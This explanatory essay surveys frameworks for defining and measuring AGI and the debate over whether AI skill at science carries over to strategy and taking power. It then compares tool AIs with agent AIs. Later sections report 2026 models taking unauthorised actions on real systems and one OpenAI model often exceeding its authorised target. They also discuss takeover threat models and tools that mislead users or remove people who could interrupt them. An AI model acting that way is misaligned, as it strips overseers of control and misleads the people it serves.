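A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore called them Emerging AGI. They recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels along with the overall grade, partly because the order in which a system gains skills could affect safety. For instance, a system might become strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

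The grid makes some arguments about AGI easier to follow, because people who seem to disagree about a system may only be using different rows. When Agüera y Arcas says that language models are already AGI, he means what the framework calls Emerging AGI. Most older definitions correspond to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work corresponds to Exceptional AGI.

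A separate scale covers autonomy, in the sense of how much people let a system do without their direction:

| Level | Role of the AI | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals |
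| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does parts of the task |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

Greater capability makes the higher autonomy levels feasible, but nobody has to use them. A hospital could use a very capable system strictly as a consultant. A model with a single performance level can therefore have different autonomy levels in different products.

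The framework grades performance more finely than generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as binary, and they propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

The word "most" causes a further problem. Suppose there were 100 cognitive tasks, all equally important. A system at the 90th percentile on 60 of them, including learning new skills, would apparently count as Expert AGI even if it couldn't do the other 40 at all, while a system at the 49th percentile on all 100 would be only Emerging. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, and they didn't supply one.

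### Ten equally weighted domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists the cognitive abilities this requires, using categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This model of human intelligence is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus are among the paper's co-authors.

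Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The domains break down into narrower abilities with points of their own. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. The scores for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, were:

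| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could retain new information from one session to the next.

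The total score depends on how the domains are weighted. Doubling the weight of the three memory domains would reduce GPT-5's score from 57% to 50%. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics instead would raise it to 66%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one of many reasonable choices. The conclusion that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 is much safer, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain, so no set of weights could reverse the order.

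A bigger problem is that high scores elsewhere can make up for a missing faculty. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) notes that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets 9 points for speed, and questions whether a system that can't retain anything is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall yet be severely impaired by a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

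One could try to fix this by using a different average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten domain scores divided by ten. A geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would score 0%, the same as GPT-4, which is hardly more informative than 57%. A system with 1% for memory storage and full marks elsewhere would get 63% by the geometric mean and 90% by the arithmetic mean. Both figures are defensible, but neither shows which faculty is missing.

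The scoring is less exact than the percentages suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but leave people to judge whether a system can do them, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains in McGrew's list that their definition excludes. Excluding them is sensible for a test of cognition, but a score of 100% would not show that a system could do a plumber's job.

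Newer models are largely missing from this scale. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper predicted in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but there seems to be no published score to check this against. AGI Society also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

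### Profiles instead of a total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor to its Levels framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the single grade with separate scores for ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Legg, one of its authors, had helped propose a single number for all of intelligence nineteen years earlier.

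An evaluator gives the system varied tasks for each of ten faculties, has a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, and calculates the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. This rule deals with amnesia better than a total score does, because high scores in the other nine faculties can't make up for poor memory.

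The framework is so far a plan for measurement, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with three hypothetical systems. They say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

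Burnell's and Hendrycks's groups also differ over whether abilities that depend on aids such as search tools should count. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions" that make up for poor memory and create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, with its built-in tools, partly because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They acknowledge that when a system looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they say, the people it is compared with should have the same tools.

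Whether the memory is inside the model matters most for predicting where a system will fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working well when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

### Human percentiles and leaked tests

A system's percentile can change greatly depending on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system that writes bad Icelandic would beat almost everyone in a representative sample of the world's adults, because hardly any of them know the language, but it would rank near the bottom among Icelandic speakers.

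Beating the median person in every faculty is also much harder than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would manage it, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the proportion. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be one in eleven. Most people would therefore fail this test, and a system could fail it and still be more capable overall than most individuals.

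Leaked test questions are a problem for any of these measures that relies on a fixed set of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes train on material similar or identical to the tests, and suggest rephrasing the questions to detect this. Burnell and colleagues want private tests and independent checks of the results. On Chollet's measure, a leak is experience that the evaluator hasn't counted, so the system seems to learn faster than it does.

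Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' method might make some leaks easier to notice. Suppose the even system, which solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, then memorises leaked answers to half of the harder tasks. Its capability rises from 5 to 7.5, its spread rises from 0 to 2.5, and its generality falls from infinity to 0.4. A sudden rise in capability with a fall in generality would be a reason to check for leaked answers, but not proof of them, because genuine progress in a few subjects produces the same pattern.

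### What a system will try to do

Even a perfect measure of generality would leave out what a system tends to do with its abilities. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks and how far it shares human values. They consider propensities critical to safety but outside the scope of their framework. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that Chollet's definition also leaves out whether a system sets its own goals. So does Legg and Hutter's formula, where the goals come from the environment.

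Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, for example by asking for a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, which GPT-5 earned. The test shows whether a model can produce a plan when asked, but not whether it would make plans of its own. Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale comes closest to addressing this, but it records how people have chosen to divide work with the system. A system used as a consultant could have the same propensities as one used as an agent but fewer chances to act on them.

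## Can systems be classified by what they are relatively best at?

One way to classify an AI system is by its comparative advantage, meaning what it does best relative to some other party, usually people. The idea comes from economics. Suppose a surgeon types twice as fast as her secretary and is a thousand times better at surgery. She has an absolute advantage at both tasks, but her comparative advantage is in surgery. The secretary's is in typing, where the gap between them is smaller.

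Economists use this idea to explain why she should still hire him. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, extends it to AI, arguing that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the economic model relies on simplifying assumptions, which break down when conditions differ too much from those it was developed for. Whoever is right about jobs, the surgeon example complicates classifying AI, because a system can have a comparative disadvantage at a task and still do it far better than any person.

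### Replacing the word "narrow"

*Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) summarises for general readers a debate between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the online discussion that followed, someone asked Ngo whether he was really asking if the first AI able to do some world-changing task would be general or narrow. Ngo preferred to ask whether that AI would have a strong comparative advantage over people in the task.

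Ngo didn't expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by current standards, but he hoped it would be much worse at gaining power than at science. He also suggested that "agency" means something close to a comparative advantage in gaining power. This is an unusual use of the word, since a system could pursue goals persistently and still be very bad at gaining power.

Ngo illustrated the idea with human evolution. Humans took over the world without proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics.

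A reader replied that this example shows only the order in which people did things, which depends on what they wanted as well as what they could do. It would be fairer to imagine one history in which humanity's main goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis and another in which the goal was to take over the world, and ask which they would reach sooner. Likewise, if an AI model has proved many theorems and never tried to gain power, its record doesn't show how good it would be at gaining power.

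### How a constant ratio can become dangerous

Suppose a person scores 1 at theorem-proving and 1 at strategy, meaning the mixture of planning, persuasion and manoeuvring that it takes to gain power. Two AI systems score as follows:

| | Theorem-proving | Strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| First system | 10 | 0.5 | 20 to 1 |
| Successor | 1,000 | 50 | 20 to 1 |

The first system is ten times better than the person at proving theorems but only half as good at strategy, so the person could probably outwit it. The successor has the same comparative advantage but is 50 times better than the person at strategy. A classification based only on the ratio would put both systems in the same class, although only the successor could easily outmanoeuvre people.

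Ngo conceded this limit, writing that at some point systems will be general and agentic enough to take over fairly easily even if that isn't their comparative advantage. He thought the idea might still apply to the first systems capable of some hugely important task, which was the case he cared about.

The ratio is more useful alongside two absolute levels. Let U be the level of scientific ability that the important task requires, D the level of strategic ability at which a system becomes dangerous, and r the ratio of the system's scientific score to its strategic score. When its science reaches U, its strategy will be U ÷ r, so it will be useful before it is dangerous only if:

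U ÷ r < D, which is the same as r > U ÷ D

If strategy became dangerous at a score of 5 and systems scored 20 times as high in science as in strategy, people could use systems with scientific scores below 100. If the task needed a scientific score of 1,000, the ratio would have to be more than 200. Nobody knows what strategy score would be dangerous in real systems or what scientific score the task would need, and the ratio may change as systems improve.

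A system's comparative advantage can also depend on the units used to measure performance. Suppose a person gets 45% of the answers right on a theorem test and 20% on a strategy test, while an AI gets 90% and 50%. The AI gets twice as many answers right as the person on theorems and 2.5 times as many on strategy, so its comparative advantage seems to be in strategy. But the person makes 5.5 times as many mistakes as the AI on theorems (55% against 10%) and only 1.6 times as many on strategy (80% against 50%), so by that measure the AI's comparative advantage is in theorems. Measures with a natural unit, such as time horizons, avoid some of this problem, but most benchmarks report percentages.

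### Does skill at science carry over to strategy?

Ngo's hope depends on whether an AI can become very good at science while remaining fairly poor at strategy, which he and Yudkowsky argued about in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected that once AGI existed, only a few developers would have it for, at best, three months to two years. He thought somebody would have to use it during that time to stop others from destroying the world with theirs, which he called a pivotal act. The practical question was therefore whether an AI could be good enough for a pivotal act without being good enough to take over.

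In the written follow-up to his conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo pointed out that several of AI's "grand challenges" had been met by systems far less general than people had expected. The algorithm that beat humans at chess is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required a more flexible learning algorithm, but the resulting players were nowhere near generalising to anything else, and he thought the same of the systems for StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

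Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known failed prediction about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and if you asked it for a game it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

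Deep Blue thoroughly refuted Hofstadter. Davis notes that it couldn't discuss poetry or even answer "What is checkmate?", and could only produce extraordinarily good moves. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Writing after Kasparov beat the machine in 1996, he credited the win to Kasparov's ability to step outside the game and work out where his opponent was weak. That ability was not enough for Kasparov to win the rematch a year later.

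Hofstadter wrongly assumed that a machine would need everything a person uses to play chess. Deep Blue made up for what it lacked with an enormous search. The same could happen in other fields, but some tasks may not allow such substitutes.

#### Handaxes and red cars

Ngo's other main argument was that evolution hardly optimised human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that is as good as Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but replied that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other.

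Yudkowsky compared proving theorems and manipulating people to driving cars of different colours. A developer might train an AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but couldn't make one that was very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. His main example of skills carrying over between tasks is humans, who have no part of the brain for designing cars and who prove theorems by reusing reasoning that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. He argued that if skills can carry over from handaxes to theorems, they could also carry over from theorems to manipulating people.

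Ngo thought we also have the opposite bias, a tendency to lump different human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the separate brain areas that serve them would be more likely to assume that anything able to see could also hear.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then disagreed about why human abilities extend so far beyond the conditions in which they evolved. Ngo said that evolution had shaped people's pursuit of goals for a different environment, and that this pursuit works in new environments only because people can reflect on it or because the new environments are strongly similar to the old one. In a second conversation, Yudkowsky called this false. He said that the underlying pattern is simple even though the brain is large, and that a simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities.

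Ngo's explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees leads to the opposite conclusion. The two species have very similar brains and separated recently in evolutionary terms, so he doubted that humans owe their success to a fundamentally new way of thinking. He claimed that chimpanzees have general intelligence, but that evolution never directed it toward skills like developing technology, partly because they had no culture in which knowledge could accumulate. If so, a generally intelligent system may stay bad at a task until something directs its intelligence toward that task.

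Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, commented that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. This is a good objection to relying on the chimpanzee example. The example shows that some skills don't carry over, but the skills an AI needs for science may be much closer to those it needs for strategy.

#### Where they agreed

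Both men thought that mathematics might be an exception. Yudkowsky allowed that a "shallow mind" might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching very deeply. He expected skill at theorem-proving to generalise relatively slowly to taking over the world. Commenting on Ngo's follow-up, he said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but he was much less comfortable with the idea of one designing advanced nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

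Yudkowsky worried more about science than mathematics because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to devise experiments to choose between them, which requires planning. He considered analyzing data that somebody else had collected more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science.

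Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI could have a strong comparative advantage in mathematics. They disagreed about whether safer skills like this would be useful enough. Yudkowsky would have switched to mathematics immediately if a machine-checked proof could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs or data analysis. Ngo hoped research on aligning AI with human intentions could fill this role. Yudkowsky thought such research had very little in common with producing proofs, because it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He also argued that the ability to plan is dangerous in itself, even in a system that only describes its plans.

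Ngo and Yudkowsky also read the evidence from GPT-3 differently. Ngo took it to show that a system could do many reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and didn't think that simply making such models larger would produce AGI. Ngo saw memorisation and general intelligence as the ends of a continuous spectrum, because he thought a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them. He admitted that he formed this view after seeing what the GPT models could do, so he deserved less credit than if he had predicted their success.

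Ngo imagined a system trained on scientific work lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because it had never needed a long-term memory. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. A year is much more than ten times as long as a day, though, so this example couldn't settle how far such a system's abilities would extend.

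### Do benchmark scores rise together?

If AI skills are largely independent, models that do well on one kind of test should often do badly on another. Researchers have checked this by applying factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, to tables of benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every model that was good at one test was equally good at the rest, a single component would account for nearly all of the variation.

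*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines 39 benchmarks into one index of capability. The first component accounted for about half the variation in the scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar across benchmarks, including those for graduate-level science, programming and mathematics, so Epoch called it general capability.

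The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights on benchmarks of acting in a computer environment, such as doing office work or operating a desktop, and negative weights on benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest scores were all from OpenAI. The component was borderline significant, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, so the exact weights may not be reliable.

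Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), supports the general pattern. It compares each Claude model's scores in software engineering and mathematics with its overall capability. The advantage in software engineering persisted across most generations, but the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their overall score in mathematics.

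Claudiness is evidence that developers can make a model relatively better at acting than at mathematics. Ngo hoped for roughly the reverse, a system better at intellectual work than at action, and the finding suggests that this might be possible too. But Claudiness accounted for far less of the variation than the general component did, and models that improved on one benchmark tended to improve on many others.

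#### Other factor analyses

Other studies have also found a large common factor, though their percentages aren't directly comparable because they used different methods and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two of them. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models and found several correlated abilities, including comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, with comprehension explaining the most shared variation (33%). Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an "artificial general ability" factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in their results, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

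The figure was higher in a later study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic cognitive abilities. A common factor can thus come from the choice of tests as well as from the models.

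Some studies suggest that particular skills do come apart:

- *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a separate ability for each academic subject. Most lie close to a general one, but college and high-school mathematics and physics depart from it clearly.
- *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that mathematical skill depends strongly on how much data a model learns from, while common-sense reasoning depends more on the model's size.
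- *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds a creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. After the analysis removed the effect of on-the-spot reasoning, a single factor still explained 76.8%.

The creativity result could mean that creativity is a separate ability, or that the reasoning test measured general capability imperfectly and the part it missed looked like creativity.

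#### What a general factor leaves open

Epoch suggests two explanations for its general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers do separate work on each. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

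Across a whole school, reading and jumping scores correlate strongly because older children are better at both, but teaching a child to read won't make her jump further. AI models' scores on different skills can correlate for a similar reason, since newer models come from companies with more computing power, data and staff, which help with almost every skill. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's effort on programming didn't by itself make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

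A large general factor is also compatible with a large comparative advantage over people. Suppose a developer released ten successive systems, each better than the last and each scoring 20 times as high on theorem-proving as on strategy. The two scores would rise in proportion, so a single factor would explain all the variation, even though every system was far better at theorems than at strategy by human standards. The index behind Epoch's comparison would also miss this advantage, because it reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not for people.

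Epoch's index assumes that one number describes each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports that this number predicts benchmark scores well but that some models have particular specialisations. For example, one model might be better than another at programming but worse at understanding images. None of the benchmarks Epoch lists for its two components directly tests whether a model could gain and keep power, so the analysis provides little evidence about the skill that matters most in Ngo's argument.

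### The jagged frontier

To measure comparative advantage, researchers have to compare AI with people on the same tasks. The best-known experiment of this kind used GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic consulting tasks, some of which the researchers had judged to be within the model's abilities and some beyond them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises the results.

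On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it worked 23% to 28% faster than the control group, and the quality of their work was 40% higher on average. Below-average performers improved by 43% and above-average performers by 17%. On tasks beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were also faster and their recommendations were better in quality, but their share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower.

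Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this boundary a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models this unevenness mathematically, with pockets of high competence and holes where errors are common. It concludes that even a system with excellent average performance can be hard to use productively if people can't tell where the holes are.

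Labels such as "has a comparative advantage in science" are too broad if neighbouring tasks differ this much. Science will contain tasks at which the system is relatively good and others at which it is relatively bad, and so will strategy. For example, a system might write very persuasive messages but lose track of a plan after a week.

Later models are much stronger than GPT-4 but still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, called their capabilities "jagged" and noted that simple errors could derail them during projects with many steps. It concluded that this variation makes a system's capabilities hard to assess with a single metric.

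The largest recent gap is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models with 85 problems of 17 kinds, such as counting the regions in a picture. People solve them by looking repeatedly at different parts of the image. Three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, got 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and programming. All three people scored above 94%, so a larger sample would hardly change the result.

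The gaps are smaller in business. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models on 615 questions based on business cases. Scores averaged 70.9% on identifying business opportunities and were close to perfect on well-defined analysis. Taking the best of the three answers to each question raised the score to 92.8%, 4.5 points above the leading model alone. The models have partly different weaknesses, so someone using all three could compensate for some of them.

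AI agents' performance also varies between tasks within AI research. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested agents that design machine-learning methods, in 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material. The agents matched or beat the best human-designed method in ten combinations, but eight of those were on the same task, recognising emotions in text. They never did so on three of the six tasks.

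Lists of lasting human advantages can become outdated quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has passed the human baseline on graduate-level science questions and difficult medical diagnoses, while people are ahead at household chores and unfamiliar visual puzzles. However, some of its AI scores are several years old, and it notes that systems have improved since one of them was recorded. A comparative disadvantage measured in 2023 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

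A persistent weakness protects people only if the dangerous task requires the missing skill and the system has no substitute for it. Go programs that could beat the world's best players had a weakness that even intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Similarly, an AI that can't count the regions in a picture might still be able to break into a computer network, because that mostly involves text.

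### Mathematics and unauthorised actions in 2026

General-purpose models solved open mathematics problems in 2026. Epoch's FrontierMath results included problems associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician known for posing many problems he left unsolved. OpenAI published manuscripts of further results, though nobody has yet verified all of them. That year, models of the same generation also took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

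The mathematical results are consistent with both Ngo's and Yudkowsky's views. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving well before it was general enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected more transfer between skills, but he too accepted that an AI might prove a major theorem first. The results are evidence against the view, which Hofstadter held about chess, that a machine capable of such work would have to be like a person in other ways.

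The kind of system that solved open problems in 2026 gives Ngo's view less support. His examples from chess, Go and protein folding were all specialised systems that could do almost nothing else. The 2026 systems were general-purpose models, and leading models of this kind can also write software and operate computers. An AI that is excellent at mathematics may therefore also have considerable practical skills, if only because developers find it worthwhile to build one model with both.

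This doesn't prove that mathematical skill carried over to practical tasks, which Yudkowsky's argument requires, because developers also train their models directly on programming and computer use. In Epoch's contingent world, a model could be good at both mathematics and operating computers because its developer trained each skill separately. A developer could then leave out some of the practical training and get a safer model that was still good at mathematics, though it would probably be harder to sell.

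These models took some actions on real systems that nobody had authorised, which weakens any hope that a comparative advantage in intellectual work would by itself keep a model harmless. But getting around a restriction or into a computer system is only a small part of gaining power. A system might also need to acquire resources, win people's cooperation and hide its intentions for months, and the incidents don't show how good the models are at those things.

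A comparative advantage also does not predict whether a model will use an ability without permission. When OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target, Sol often did and the more capable Astra never did, so the difference came at least partly from how the models tended to behave.

A more direct test of the dispute would be to train one model mainly on mathematics and science, train a similar one on practical tasks as well, and compare how quickly each improved at strategy. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if the first model kept pace with the second, and Ngo's would be stronger if it fell far behind even as its science improved. Epoch AI proposes a cheaper test: find a benchmark of some unusual skill that hasn't leaked into training data and see whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data,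 so they can't tell which skills are unusual for those models.

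## Is the line between tools and agents a real one?

AI systems can also be classified by what they do with their conclusions. A tool AI returns answers or designs for people to use, while an agent acts on them itself. If the difference is real, it matters a great deal for safety, because a tool could be superhuman at strategy and still leave every decision to people.

### Computing without acting

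The best-known case for tools is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). In it, Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to work out how to give an extremely powerful AI goals that fit human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the design. He thought an AI without any such goals would be safer.

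Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it or ignore it. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out.

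Karnofsky thought this should be "our default picture" of AGI, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one. He also suspected, with less confidence, that any intelligent system would have to consider and score its options before acting, so programmers could always leave out the action.

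Karnofsky had answers to the usual objections. A tool could report what data it needed and why, instead of collecting the data itself. Self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Somebody might still build an agent to gain power, but he doubted that a person so reckless would use the institute's theory of safe goals, and thought security measures would be a better response.

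Yudkowsky's main reply, as summarised in *Superintelligence 16* (Grace, 2014), was that a safe tool is hard to specify formally. To "just make suggestions", a program would have to understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, search for a good plan without checking every possibility, and explain what it found. The explanation may be the hardest part. The full explanation of a Deep Blue chess move, for example, is a search through more positions than anyone could read. Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the default. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without the user's approval, but people overlook this and notice the software that requires their approval.

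Another worry is that a tool would mislead its user. This depends on what the tool scores, and Grace distinguishes a search for the best plan from a search for the best message. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 if the user followed it, but it sounds so unpleasant that only 10% of users would. Plan B would be worth 40, and 90% would follow it. A search for the best plan would return A, while a search for the best message would return B because users are much more likely to follow it.

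| What the tool could show | Score as a plan | Score as a message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest account of plan A | 100 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| Honest account of plan B | 40 | 90% × 40 = 36 |
| Misleading account of plan A that persuades 90% | No higher than the honest account | 90% × 100 = 90 |

Suppose a tool's best plan is one that most users would reject if it were described honestly. If the tool scores plans, misleading users doesn't raise the plan's score, so the tool recommends it and most users say no. If the tool instead scores messages by their expected results, it will choose a misleading description. Karnofsky's design scores plans, so it avoids this problem, although Grace notes that a user could still miss something harmful in an honestly described plan.

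### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided advanced AI into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined one of them, the tool, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the other three types, and a reader's comment on her next set gives Bostrom's definition of a tool.

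| Type | What it does | What people still do | Simple example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Ask the questions and act on the answers | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Give each command | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-term goals | Perhaps nothing after starting it | Automated trading system |
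| Tool | Performs a function without having goals by design | Decide what to use it for | Route planner |

The calculator is Bostrom's example, and the route planner is Karnofsky's. A member of the reading group suggested the robot and the trading system. "Sovereign" sounds grand, but Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job without supervision would count as one.

The table mixes two properties, which Grace calls oversight and goal-directedness. Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ mainly in oversight, meaning how much say people have while the system works. Tools differ from the others in goal-directedness. An oracle can be a tool, or an agent that can act only by answering questions. A system can also lack both properties. Grace imagines a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular books about them, without supervision or a particular result to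 aim for.

Bostrom didn't think the types differed in what they could ultimately do, because each could more or less imitate the others. For instance, an oracle whose owner keeps asking what to do next, and always obeys, is in practice running the owner's affairs. It also isn't obvious which type is safest. An oracle that works perfectly can still serve a bad owner. A genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval, but this is a limited safeguard, because a genie that has unknowingly misunderstood what people value won't know which details to mention.

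Bostrom also doubted that a powerful tool would remain a tool, in a passage that Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. Suppose programmers specify only what counts as a solution and leave the software to search for one. A sophisticated search may start by planning how to search, and that plan might include acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. This would cause harm only if the software carried out the plan instead of displaying it. Bostrom's argument therefore applies best to software that manages its own computing resources, which already has some of an agent's powers.

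Grace adds that a tool can be useful without searching for ways to bring about an outcome. For example, it might describe the main consequences of a user's own plan. Its designers would then select its answers for accuracy rather than for their effect on the world.

### Many services instead of one agent

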